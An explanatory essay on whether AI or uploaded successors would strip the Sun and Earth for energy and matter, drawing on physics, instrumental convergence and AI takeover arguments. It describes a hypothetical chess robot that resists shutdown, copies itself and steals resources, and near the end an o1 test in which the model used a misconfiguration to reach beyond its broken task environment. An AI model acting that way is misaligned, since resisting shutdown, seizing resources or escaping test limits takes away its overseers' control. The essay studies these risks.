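# Would humanity's successors need the resources of the solar system, and would taking them destroy life on Earth?

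## What is the argument, and what are the quantities involved?

Some writers on the long-term future expect humans to hand over, or lose, most of their power to minds of another kind. They expect those minds to use the energy of the Sun and the matter of the planets on an enormous scale. In the most pessimistic version of this view, life on Earth ends as a side effect, because the new minds take the sunlight, the land or the living material itself. Critics answer that nearly all the energy and matter lies away from Earth, so the new minds would give up little by sparing it, or that machines and living things need such different things that they have little to fight over. The dispute draws on astronomy, climate physics, ecology and research on artificial intelligence (AI).

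"Successors" here means whatever minds come to hold most of the power that humans hold now. They might be AI systems, in particular superintelligences, which would be much more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task. They might also be uploaded minds (people whose minds run as software from a detailed copy of the brain), or distant descendants of either. The same physics applies to all of them, but their values could differ greatly. An uploaded person would presumably start out with a human's attachments, while an AI system might be an indifferent successor, one that gives no weight, for or against, to whether humans or other living things survive. Saying that such a system "wants" something means only that it reliably acts to bring it about.

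### From Dyson to Yudkowsky

The idea of using a whole star grew out of the search for alien civilisations. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson, in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, published in *Science*, asked how astronomers might detect a civilisation that had no interest in sending signals. He reasoned that such a civilisation would probably be millions of years old and would have grown to the limits of its matter and energy supplies. Using our solar system as the model, he set those limits at the mass of Jupiter and the total energy output of the Sun.

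He then argued that use on this scale is "not absurd". Industry that grows by 1% a year becomes a trillion times larger in about 3,000 years. Taking Jupiter apart would need about as much energy as the Sun gives off in 800 years. Spread over a sphere at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun, Jupiter's mass would make a layer two to three metres thick, which he thought was enough to provide living space and hold the machinery for using the sunlight. The star would look dark from outside, but the structure would glow in the infrared, because the energy used there would end up as heat that it had to radiate away.

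Dyson meant a loose swarm of objects on independent orbits. Many readers pictured a solid shell, and he replied the same year that one was "mechanically impossible" (Wright 2020). A very large number of orbiting collectors is therefore called a Dyson swarm, and the complete version a Dyson sphere. Dyson credited the idea to Olaf Stapledon's novel *Star Maker* (1937). Sandberg, in *Dyson Sphere FAQ*, suggests that Stapledon may have got it from the scientist J. D. Bernal, who imagined hollow globes built mostly from asteroids and the rings of Saturn.

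Dyson wrote, "I do not argue that this is what will happen in our system", and according to Centauri Dreams' *The Dyson Sphere Search* (2022), he called the sphere "a little joke" in a 2008 interview. His report does not discuss what would happen to life on Earth, though a swarm at the distance he chose would be outside Earth's orbit and would not block its sunlight.

The roboticist Hans Moravec brought the idea home. In *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999) he described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, and expected them to do most of their growing in space. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI safety, supplied the darker reading. In a chapter for the volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagined an AI that learns to build machines atom by atom, perhaps within a week of becoming able to design proteins, and that can then rearrange all the matter in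 the solar system to suit its goal. Such an AI would need no hatred to kill people, since "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else." (He also judged that AI would arrive before uploaded minds, because running a scanned brain takes far more computing power than the brain itself contains.)

The subject has since appeared in work closer to policy. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists races to grab resources beyond Earth among the challenges that fast AI progress could bring.

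### Five claims in one sentence

Yudkowsky's remark about atoms packs several claims together. He later unpacked his case himself, listing separate statements about dangerous AI and asking the economist Bryan Caplan which of them he denied. Caplan (2016) answered them one by one, and agreed at once that AIs are not "automatically nice". The argument about resources comes apart in the same way:

1. Successors want more of what energy and matter buy.
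2. They are able to take it.
3. What they take includes Earth or the sunlight that reaches it.
4. The taking kills living things.
5. Nothing makes them hold back.

Any of the five claims could be false while the others are true. Dyson inferred the demand for resources from population growth, whereas writers on AI more often appeal to instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as energy, matter and security. But a successor with a modest goal might achieve it and stop seeking more resources.

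The argument that humanity's successors would be able to take the solar system's resources relies heavily on Yudkowsky's one-week route to atomic machinery, which he presented as "strictly something I am thinking of". If industry grew over decades instead, people would have time to notice and perhaps to interfere.

*But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) addresses the objection that an AI could take resources from asteroids instead of Earth. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replies that an AI need not choose, because it can harvest both the Sun and the biosphere (all living things on Earth together with the conditions that keep them alive). For an indifferent AI, the relevant test is whether the biosphere yields more energy than it takes to collect. He adds that if the AI encloses the Sun, whatever it has not burned will freeze. Soares recalls, warning that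 he has not checked the calculation in years, that burning a square metre of biosphere gives about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on it. If he is right, the second reason seems much stronger, because the biosphere could be burned only once, for about as much energy as it receives from the Sun in ten days.

Whether taking resources would destroy life on Earth depends on what humanity's successors take and where. *How to sustain the terrestrial biosphere in the Anthropocene?* (Kleidon 2022) describes a mild version of this process that is already under way. Photosynthesis supplies the energy for food webs, so when people turn forest into cropland, they leave less energy for other species, and wildlife declines. *Empowering the Earth system by technology* (Kleidon 2020) estimates that the human food supply takes about 5% of the energy that land plants capture. But the same paper also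 shows how people could take energy with little harm to other life. Solar panels on about 400,000 square kilometres of barren land, roughly the area of Germany, could meet all of humanity's 2017 energy demand while shading few plants.

That leaves restraint, which might come from affection, trade, law or fear. In a reply to Soares, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that sparing humans would take so few resources that even a faint preference either way would decide whether they survive. Soares deliberately limited his essay to an AI with no such preference, and he acknowledges that a complete case for doom needs a further argument that AI will not care.

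Because the argument needs all five claims, moderate doubts about each of them add up. If, for illustration, each had a four-in-five chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold would be about a third (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Even if one of the claims is false, successors could still kill people for reasons that have little to do with resources. Soares argues that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and that removing them may be easier than policing them. Christiano raises the possibility of a war between AI systems in which people get in the way.

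### Three outcomes that need not come together

Writers on this subject often conflate three different disasters: humans losing control, humans dying out, and the biosphere being destroyed. Each can happen without at least one of the others.

Humanity could survive losing control to AI. In a "takeover", AI systems would seize effectively all power against the wishes of the people who built them, but they might then leave humanity a reserve, or a whole planet, to live on. Christiano thought a takeover would be "reasonably likely" to involve billions of deaths, but put the chance nearer 50% than 99%. Another commenter under Soares's essay gave a 50% chance that an AI that had seized power would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that, if it did, it would kill everyone. Together these give about a one in three chance of extinction after a takeover, though the commenter later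 added that both outcomes now seemed notably less likely. These are rough personal guesses, and nobody has data that could do much to correct them.

Humans could go extinct without the planet being ruined. An AI system too weak to beat humanity in any gentler way might release a disease that infects only people, and forests would then spread into the cities. In a peaceful version, everyone chooses to become an uploaded mind and nobody has children. Whether that counts as extinction depends on whether an upload is the same person as the original, which philosophers dispute.

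Finally, the biosphere could die even if humans stay in charge. In *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2025), the astrophysicists Balbi and Lingam calculated what happens to an Earth-like planet whose inhabitants keep increasing their energy use. Using energy leaves behind waste heat, which a planet can lose only by radiating it to space. If energy use grows by about 1% a year, the planet becomes uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years of the start of that growth. Clean energy from nuclear reactors would not help, because reactors release heat too. The model is deliberately simple, with one average temperature for the whole planet, and it assumes that growth continues on the surface and never slows or moves into space. Still, the scenario involves no AI or takeover, and the people responsible might survive in sealed habitats.

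One commenter on Soares's essay objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. The commenter argued that telling people they will almost certainly die could mislead them, because the firmer claim is that humanity will lose most of its future. Soares rejected the charge, saying he could see no plausible future for humanity that did not pass through something he would call death.

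### Watts

Most of the disagreements about resources are about power, the rate at which something uses or supplies energy. Power is measured in watts (W). One watt is one joule per second, and a joule is about the energy it takes to lift a small apple one metre. A kettle uses about 2,000 W. Kleidon puts the average power use of a 75-kilogram human body at about 100 W. Larger flows are easier to write in powers of ten. One terawatt (TW) is 10¹² W, or a million million watts.

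The International Astronomical Union's *Resolution B3 on recommended nominal conversion constants* (2015) sets standard values of 3.828 × 10²⁶ W for the Sun's output and 1,361 W for the sunlight that crosses each square metre at the Earth's distance. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with a radius of 6,378 kilometres and an area of about 1.28 × 10¹⁴ square metres. It therefore receives about 1.74 × 10¹⁷ W, or one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output, and reflects about 30% of that back into space.

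Kleidon gives about 220 TW for photosynthesis on land and in the sea combined. In a later paper he gives 40,000 joules for each gram of carbon that plants and algae fix, which can be used to check the total. At that rate, 220 TW corresponds to roughly 170 billion tonnes of carbon a year.

The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts world energy supply in 2025 at over 600 exajoules (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules), an average of 1.9 × 10¹³ W. This is close to the total Balbi and Lingam use for 2022, slightly more than 2 × 10¹³ W. The 20 W figure for a human brain is the usual textbook value in physiology, and is a fifth of the power of the whole body.

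| Flow of energy | Power (W) | Share of the Sun's output | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun's total output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 1 | IAU |
| Sunlight that Earth intercepts | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Calculated from IAU values |
| Photosynthesis worldwide | 2.2 × 10¹⁴ | 6 × 10⁻¹³ | Kleidon |
| Human energy use | 2 × 10¹³ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | Energy Institute; Balbi and Lingam |
| One human brain | 20 | 5 × 10⁻²⁶ | Standard physiological value |

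Living things turn only about 0.13% of the sunlight that Earth intercepts into food, and all of human industry uses about a tenth as much energy as photosynthesis captures. Earth receives about as much energy from sunlight in one hour as humanity uses in a year.

If human energy use kept growing by 1% a year, in about 900 years it would equal all the sunlight that Earth intercepts, which is why the planets in Balbi and Lingam's model overheat when they do. In about 3,000 years it would equal the Sun's whole output, which is close to Dyson's figure. At the 1.7% growth that the Energy Institute recorded for 2025, these times shorten to about 540 and 1,800 years. At either rate, an industry that stayed on Earth would overheat the planet many centuries before its energy use reached the Sun's output.

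## How much energy and matter would successors need?

Uploaded minds and AI systems would need no food or farmland, but they would need computers, which take matter to build and energy to run. Physics sets a minimum for that energy, whatever the successors' values.

### Why thinking costs energy

Erasing a bit means setting it to 0, whether it was 0 or 1 before. At the smallest scale, different physical states always stay different, so the information about the bit's earlier value must go somewhere. Lloyd points out in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that if it goes into another bit, it has only moved. Otherwise it ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer made this argument in 1961, and the minimum energy it implies for erasing a bit is known as Landauer's limit.

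Erasing one bit adds at least k ln 2 of entropy (roughly, disorder) to the surroundings, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. By the definition of temperature, adding entropy to something at temperature T takes heat equal to T times that entropy. Erasing a bit therefore takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, which is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin (a warm room).

Real chips use far more energy than this minimum. Nvidia's Blackwell B200, a common chip in AI data centres, draws about 1,000 W. By the manufacturer's figures, it does a little over 2 × 10¹⁵ additions or multiplications of 16-bit numbers a second, or about 5 × 10⁻¹³ J for each one. If its circuits erase a thousand bits per operation, which is a rough guess, the chip uses about 170,000 times the minimum.

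The limit applies only to steps that discard information, so a computer can avoid it by using steps that discard none. A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, discards nothing, since anyone who sees the output can work out the input. An AND gate discards information, because three of its four possible inputs give the same output. In 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any calculation using only steps that discard nothing. The computer keeps all its intermediate results, copies out the answer, and then runs backwards to where it began. In principle, such reversible computing uses almost no energy, but every machine makes errors, and correcting an error means erasing a bit, so the energy use depends on how often the machine goes wrong.

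Lower temperatures also help, because the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature, but they are hard to reach in space. Wright applied Landauer's limit to a Dyson sphere that uses all the Sun's light for ordinary, irreversible computing. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, the sphere would be at about 390 kelvin and perform around 10⁴⁷ logical operations a second. A vast sphere close to the temperature of interstellar space could reach 10⁴⁹. However, the power a radiator emits per unit area falls with the fourth power of its temperature, so halving the temperature to double the computing rate takes sixteen times the area and about sixteen times as much material.

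### Eight billion uploads

Suppose everyone now alive became an uploaded mind, on hardware as efficient as a brain. At 20 W each, eight billion minds would need 1.6 × 10¹¹ W, the output of about 160 large power stations and under 1% of present human energy use. All the sunlight that Earth intercepts would run about 9 × 10¹⁵ such minds, roughly a million for every person alive. The Sun's whole output would run about 2 × 10²⁵. Both totals are upper limits because they assume no light is wasted.

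Nobody has hardware like that. Redoing the calculation for present chips requires knowing how much computing a mind takes, and published estimates differ enormously. Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough to match the brain's abilities with the right software. Copying a particular person's brain could take far more. Nobody knows how much detail would preserve a person, but *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, gave figures for several levels. A model that only tracks when each neuron fires needs about 10¹⁸ operations a second. Modelling the electrical behaviour of each cell's branches takes about 10²², and adding the cell's chemistry takes about 10²⁵.

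The table uses the B200's efficiency, rounded to 2 × 10¹² operations per joule, and leaves out cooling.

| Computing per mind | Power per mind (W) | Power for eight billion (W) | Minds on Earth's intercepted sunlight | Minds on the Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-like hardware, 20 W | 20 | 1.6 × 10¹¹ | 9 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10¹⁵ operations a second (Carlsmith) | 500 | 4 × 10¹² | 3.5 × 10¹⁴ | 8 × 10²³ |
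| 10¹⁸, firing of neurons (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 5 × 10⁵ | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 3.5 × 10¹¹ | 8 × 10²⁰ |
| 10²², electrical detail (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 5 × 10⁹ | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 3.5 × 10⁷ | 8 × 10¹⁶ |
| 10²⁵, cell chemistry (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 5 × 10¹² | 4 × 10²² | 3.5 × 10⁴ | 8 × 10¹³ |

Eight billion uploads, one for each person alive today, would need a fifth of humanity's present energy use if each ran at 10¹⁵ operations a second, two hundred times present use at 10¹⁸, and more at higher rates. At 10²², they would need over two hundred times as much power as Earth receives from the Sun, so they could not live here, whatever they did to the biosphere. In the bottom row, each upload uses a quarter as much energy as all of humanity does now, but the whole population still uses only about a ten-thousandth of the Sun's output.

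Better chips would shrink these numbers a lot. If each operation erases a thousand bits, as guessed above, a mind that needs 10¹⁸ operations a second would run on about 3 W at Landauer's limit and room temperature. One that needs 10²² would use about 29,000 W, and eight billion of them would use about as much power as photosynthesis captures worldwide. But uploads might want to think faster than humans do. On ordinary hardware, a mind that runs a thousand times faster would use about a thousand times as much power, because it does a thousand times as many operations a second.

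The hardware would also need little matter. At 10¹⁸ operations a second, one mind would need about 500 of today's chips, which might weigh ten tonnes with their racks. Hardware for eight billion minds would then weigh 8 × 10¹³ kilograms, about as much as an asteroid four kilometres across and roughly a hundred-billionth of the Earth's mass.

### The Sun as raw material

The argument that successors would need far more than this starts from the best computer that physics allows. Lloyd's hypothetical "ultimate laptop" weighs one kilogram and fills one litre. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a clearly different state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. It can therefore take at most 2E/πħ steps a second. If all its mass counts as energy, by E = mc², the laptop has 9 × 10¹⁶ J and can perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.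 Its entropy limits its memory to about 2 × 10³¹ bits.

A computer at those limits would be a ball of radiation at hundreds of millions of degrees, which Lloyd compared to a thermonuclear explosion. He warned that there is "no guarantee that these limits will ever be attained". He also considered a milder version made of ordinary matter, with one bit stored on each atomic nucleus. Each kilogram would hold about 10²⁵ bits and perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second.

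In both versions, more mass means more computing. In *On Eating the Sun*, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor (2025) concludes that the Sun is the most valuable resource nearby, since it holds the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth. If reversible computing keeps energy use low, successors would need far more mass-energy to build computers than to run them. A Dyson swarm, which leaves the Sun in place, would then leave nearly all of the valuable mass unused. Taylor expects successors to turn at least half of the Sun's mass-energy into machines, fuel and supporting equipment within 10,000 years, and she considers that estimate conservative. She argues that advanced AI would quickly invent the necessary technologies, and that technologies are rarely lost once invented.

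At Lloyd's rate for ordinary matter, half the Sun's mass would perform about 10⁷⁰ operations a second, compared with 10⁴⁷ for Wright's Dyson sphere of irreversible computers. Anyone able to use that much computation would have an enormous incentive to do so.

Whether mass is the scarce resource depends on error rates, which Taylor does not discuss. Lloyd calculated that his one-litre machine would overheat unless it made fewer than one error in 10¹⁰ operations. Even at that rate it would have to take in and give off 4 × 10²⁶ W, slightly more than the Sun's entire output, and he concluded that real machines would have to run more slowly. The larger computer, which does 10⁷⁰ operations a second, has the same problem. The Sun's present output could power about 10⁴⁷ erasures a second at 390 kelvin, so a machine limited to that output would run short of power unless fewer than one operation in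 10²³ went wrong. It could burn fuel faster than the Sun does, but then it would have more heat to get rid of.

Taking the Sun apart on Taylor's schedule would also be hard. By Wright's figures, the Sun takes about 30 million years to give off enough energy to unbind itself completely, so removing half of it in 10,000 years would take more than a thousand times its present output. The Sun's hydrogen could supply that energy, because fusing a kilogram of it releases about three thousand times what it takes to lift a kilogram off the Sun's surface. The project may therefore be possible, but it would need an industry that uses far more power than a complete Dyson swarm could collect.

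Taylor remarks in passing that using up the Earth would probably supply more than enough computing power to work out how to use the Sun. Another rocky planet would presumably work as well, so successors would have a use for the Earth's matter but wouldn't necessarily need it.

Lloyd's limits could equally support the conclusion that successors would need very little matter. Suppose that eight billion uploads each needed 10²⁵ operations a second, the highest figure in the table, and that each operation took a thousand of Lloyd's elementary steps. Together they would use less than 1% of what one kilogram of ordinary matter could do at his rate. The kilogram's memory would give each upload about 10¹⁵ bits, at least one for every synapse in a human brain. Nobody knows how to build such a machine, or Taylor's. But technology close enough to the limits to make the Sun's mass worth taking would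 also be close enough to run uploads of everyone now alive on a machine the size of a laptop.

### Minds around black holes

In June 2025, about 25 people from astronomy, engineering, AI and philosophy met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to discuss "Dyson Minds", hypothetical machine intelligences powered by the giant black holes at the centres of galaxies (Curtis, Adams and colleagues, 2026, *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop*). Gas falling into such a black hole can radiate 10³⁷ W or more, at least 26 billion times the Sun's output.

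The report assumes that these minds would seek the largest energy source available. The participants made this working assumption to help astronomers decide where to point their telescopes. They did not derive it from anything a mind needs to do, so it is weak evidence of how much energy real successors would want. It also allows for a different fate for the solar system, since the report suggests that a civilisation might begin with its own star and later move on to richer sources.

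Larger swarms have a drawback, because signals cannot travel faster than light and so take longer to cross them. Curtis and colleagues estimate the delay at about ten minutes across a swarm around a Sun-like star, and at days to years across one around a giant black hole. They think this delay may matter more than the power supply in deciding whether a swarm forms one mind or a loose federation. Parts that wait years for an answer must do most of their thinking locally. A single mind that wants to think quickly therefore gains little from spreading around a star. A swarm on that scale suits a very large population, or a task that splits easily into independent pieces.

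Curtis and colleagues also cite Wright's argument about how far from its star a swarm should be. Colder computers do more computation per joule, but hot, compact swarms do more per kilogram of hardware, so builders short of matter rather than light would build close to the star. Around our Sun, such a swarm could sit between the Sun and the Earth, unlike the one Dyson described.

### Going inward, or waiting

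The futurist John Smart's *The transcension hypothesis* (2012) proposes that advanced civilisations move into "inner space" rather than spreading out. On this view, they work at ever smaller, denser and more efficient scales until they end up in something like a black hole. Smart considers this a regular stage of development, like the growth of an embryo, and regards civilisations that stay in ordinary space as rare failures. His idea has testable consequences, including that radio signals from each civilisation should fade out as it matures, and that planets with signs of life should be scarcer towards the centre of the galaxy, where civilisations have had longer to disappear.

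Smart (2021) writes in *The Goodness of the Universe* that "our destiny is density, and dematerialization". His main evidence there is that the most complex networks in history have always moved towards smaller and more local scales. When a reader asked what evidence connected his "networks" to the accepted theory of evolution, Smart replied that the question "may be difficult to answer well today". He also acknowledges that there is little science that could prove or disprove his wider beliefs about where intelligence is heading.

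Even if he is right about the direction, successors would not necessarily use less. Lloyd calculated that his one-kilogram computer, compressed to the size of a black hole, would still perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Its parts would communicate faster, but its memory would fall from about 10³¹ bits to about 10¹⁶. So density makes a mind quicker and more tightly connected without giving it more computing per kilogram. A civilisation moving inward might stop at a few kilograms, or it might keep adding matter to its black hole.

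*That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), by Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, proposes instead that civilisations might save their energy for later, because Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit is proportional to temperature. The faint radiation that fills space is now at about 3 kelvin and cools as the universe expands. After some 1.4 trillion years it will bottom out at about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, when a joule could erase up to 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can now. The mass-energy of the Earth could then power more computing than the mass-energy of the whole observable universe could today. The practical gain would be smaller, because below about 10⁻⁸ kelvin quantum effects rather than heat cause most of the errors. The universe will reach that temperature in about 270 billion years, when a joule could erase roughly 300 million times as many bits as it can now.

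If this is right, a civilisation that wants to compute as much as possible should gather its materials and then lie dormant, which the paper calls "aestivating", after what some animals do in hot summers. It would have little reason to hurry to enclose the Sun. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a typical star gives off less than 0.1% of its mass as energy over its life, so a civilisation able to turn matter directly into energy would lose almost nothing by letting it shine. They also note that civilisations with limited goals might stay at home and wait, since a small stock of matter would eventually satisfy them.

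Waiting would not necessarily protect Earth, because the planet's matter is exactly the sort of thing such a civilisation might put aside. And the argument for waiting may be wrong in any case. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that the real currency is "negentropy", which measures how far a system is from having settled into equilibrium. One bit of it erases one bit of error at any temperature. (This is the same Charles Bennett who showed that computing can be reversible.)

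They argue that an ideal engine running between a hot object and a cold one can do work as heat flows across, and that this work can move the entropy of a computer's errors into the colder object. The process is reversible and sends no heat into space, so the temperature of space doesn't matter. It can continue until the two objects are equally warm. Since the universe is full of objects at different temperatures, they conclude that a civilisation can compute now without giving up anything later. They say Sandberg and colleagues tacitly assumed that a computer can only dump its entropy into the background radiation.

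That would be true only for a civilisation that had taken control of all the matter it could reach and used up every temperature difference within it. Bennett and colleagues find that, until then, the cooling of the universe is another reason to take more. A civilisation can use even inert matter at the same temperature as its surroundings. Without waiting, it can build containers from the matter, trap some of the cold background radiation inside, and run an engine between that radiation and its own warmer stores. They hedge their model heavily, saying it is unclear whether the incentive to wait would survive a more realistic treatment of the expanding universe. Still, their objection to the original argument rests on textbook thermodynamics, and it seems to remove the main physical reason to wait.

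Computing slowly would still save energy. A reversible computer running at a finite speed loses energy to a kind of friction, and the loss per step is inversely proportional to the time the step takes. At half speed, the computer loses half as much energy per step and takes half as many steps a second, so friction uses a quarter of the power. Uploads who were in no hurry could live on very little power.

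### How growth reaches the Sun

These schemes for using stars, black holes or the far future are all ways to compute as much as possible. A population that stayed at eight billion minds would not need to do that. To use the Sun's entire output at 20 W each, the population would have to grow to 2 × 10²⁵, which would take 51 doublings, or about 3,600 years at 1% growth a year.

An uploaded mind, however, can be copied like any other file, so hardware and power limit the population. If both doubled every year, the population would need more power than all the sunlight Earth intercepts in about 20 years, and more than the Sun's entire output in 51. A single AI system could also come to need that much power if more computing always helped it pursue its goal, such as proving as many theorems as possible.

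More efficient hardware would not postpone this for long if the population kept growing fast. Hardware that used a thousandth of the power would let the same sunlight run a thousand times as many minds, but a population that doubled every year would grow that much in ten years.

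## Would successors want more than they need?

Eight billion uploads could live on a tiny fraction of the Sun's output, so need alone would not lead successors to enclose the Sun or take planets apart. They would do that only if they wanted more energy and matter than they needed. Writers who accept instrumental convergence expect nearly any capable mind to want more. Critics reply that for many goals, extra resources would be of no use.

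### Why a chess robot might want the Sun

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain tendencies, which he called drives, unless their builders deliberately countered them. In a conference talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. It resists anyone who tries to unplug it, because it can't win while switched off. It also copies itself onto other machines and steals resources. Omohundro expected AI systems to want space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work), since these help with almost any goal. He saw no reason to expect them to care whom they hurt in getting these resources.

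He also expected them to become maximisers of expected utility. Such an agent gives every possible outcome a number, its utility, and chooses the action with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. Omohundro's reason was that inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and burn fuel for nothing. An AI able to rewrite itself would want to remove such flaws before anyone exploited them.

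But an agent can have consistent preferences without wanting vast resources. Suppose an agent's utility is 1 when it has a cup of tea and 0 when it does not. Its preferences are consistent, yet it would gain little from controlling a star.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, refined Omohundro's idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. He claimed that certain means would make success more likely across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. His orthogonality thesis adds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. A superintelligence might therefore care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach, but it would still have a use for energy.

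Bostrom argued that a superintelligence without rivals would still have reasons to want more computing power than it needs to run its own mind. It would lack a common human motive for accumulating wealth, which is to gain status. But with mature technology, it could turn matter and energy into almost anything it valued. Once it ran out of direct uses, it could still use more resources to run faster, last longer, build backups or strengthen its defences. Acquiring them would also take little effort. An agent that launched a single successful von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from the material it finds, could gradually settle a large part of the observable universe. Even slight gains would therefore justify the expansion.

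He added that an agent caring only about its home planet would still have reason to harvest everything else, so that it could defend the planet and find better ways of using it. A successor devoted to the Earth's forests might therefore still take Mercury apart. Wanting enormous amounts of energy does not by itself imply wanting Earth's share.

Bostrom allowed for exceptions. Agents without efficient space technology may waste their resources by expanding, and latecomers may find that others have already claimed everything within reach. He also said that nobody fully understands how the possible existence of other superintelligences would change the argument.

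### A model of an indifferent agent

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) modeled the argument mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. Their model universe consists of *n* regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent divides a pool of resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. Some actions use up resources, some produce more, and some require a minimum amount. When the agent stops, it scores the final state of the universe as U = U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ, where each term depends on only one region. The agent knows what every action will do and picks a plan with the highest possible score. It is indifferent to a region if that region's term stays the same whatever happens there.

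Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for a region a "cheap lunch" if it eventually returns any resources it needed at the start and yields something extra. Building solar panels is an example, since the panels eventually return the energy used to make them.

Their main result is that every best plan takes resources from a region if three conditions hold: the agent is indifferent to the region, the region offers a cheap lunch, and the proceeds would let the agent reach a higher score in the other regions than it could without them. The proof takes any plan that leaves the region alone, adds the cheap lunch, and uses the proceeds elsewhere in the best way. The score for the region does not change and the score elsewhere rises, so the original plan was not the best one.

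Mild concern for the region does not change this. Let Δ be the largest difference that the region's state can make to the agent's score. If using the region's resources elsewhere gains the agent more than Δ, every best plan still takes from the region. Suppose a successor scores one point for each theorem it proves on computers in orbit, and can prove a million theorems without Earth's resources and a million and ten with them. It will strip the planet if a living Earth is worth less than ten points to it, and will do better to leave the planet alone if a living Earth is worth more.

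The model is therefore a counterargument to the physicist Frank Tipler, who had argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humans alone. In the model, a successor that could prove a million theorems without taking humans' resources would still prefer to take them if that let it prove ten more.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares also worked through a toy case they called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of cells that hold a 0, a 1 or an X, which stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain a unit of energy, which permanently turns the cell into an X, or use a unit of energy to switch a cell between 0 and 1. It scores points for 1s, which are worth more in some regions than in others. If the agent is indifferent to a region, and the others contain enough 0s for it to turn into 1s, it burns every cell in that region except perhaps one. If it values the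 region, it turns cells to 1 or burns them, leaving at most one 0. Either way, people who lived there and liked the original pattern would lose it.

The Bit Universe understates the usefulness of partial concern because its agent cares only about the number of 1s. An agent that instead valued a region's existing pattern, as a conservationist values an existing forest, would have a reason to leave the cells as it found them.

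In the general model, an agent may spare a region because stripping it would use more resources than it yields, because the agent can already get everything it values without it, or because it values the region's present state more than the resources it would gain. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think the first reason is unlikely to protect Earth. They cite earlier estimates that living matter holds around 10⁸ joules of chemical energy per square metre. Over the planet's whole surface, that comes to about 5 × 10²² joules, which the Sun gives off in roughly a tenth of a millisecond. Their agent would still collect this energy as long as doing so yielded any net gain.

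How far this applies to real successors depends on what the model leaves out. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their agent is more or less omniscient and stands outside the world it acts on, and that the model handles rival agents only crudely. The agent also scores only the final state, so the length of a plan and what happens along the way don't affect its choices. They describe their theorems as mathematically easy and say that readers already convinced by Omohundro will find them trivial. They proved that a certain kind of agent takes everything useful, but did not try to prove that successors would be agents of that kind. They name two ways to stay safe, which are to avoid such agents or to give them goals that include what people value.

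### Would training produce such an agent?

Yudkowsky addressed this question in a 2024 series of posts that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) republished as *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He asks why at least one superintelligence would try to use all the sunlight, rather than all of them stopping at a few gigawatts.

His simplest reason is commercial. If the AI company OpenAI built a system that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. The most easygoing minds are not the most profitable, and if OpenAI stopped at one, its competitors would keep building.

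He also argues that training for hard problems produces persistence in general. His evidence is an incident OpenAI reported from tests of its model o1's ability to break into computers. The task was to exploit a weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but a bug kept the program from starting. The model scanned the network and found that a configuration mistake gave it access to the software that managed the test's programs. After failing to repair the broken program, it started a new copy with an added command that printed the text. OpenAI said the security of its test system had not depended on the barrier o1 got past.

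OpenAI trained o1 by reinforcing chains of reasoning that led to correct answers, and o1 learned to notice mistakes, back up and try another route. Yudkowsky argues that these habits make a system good at hard problems, so a company cannot easily remove the tenacity and keep the ability. He compares o1 with the chess program Stockfish, which tries to keep every pawn even though it has no emotions. Developers could build an equally strong version that gave pawns away once a win was certain, but they would have to add something to produce that behavior.

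Stockfish plays chess far better than any human, yet it has never tried to get hold of another computer, because it searches only through chess moves. Omohundro's chess robot is dangerous because it plans over the whole world, including its own power supply. Training an AI to do scientific research or run a company would push it towards that kind of planning, so Yudkowsky's worry is reasonable for the systems companies say they want. But persisting at a task doesn't imply wanting more resources after the task is done. The o1 model, for example, took access it was not meant to have and used it for the task it had been given.

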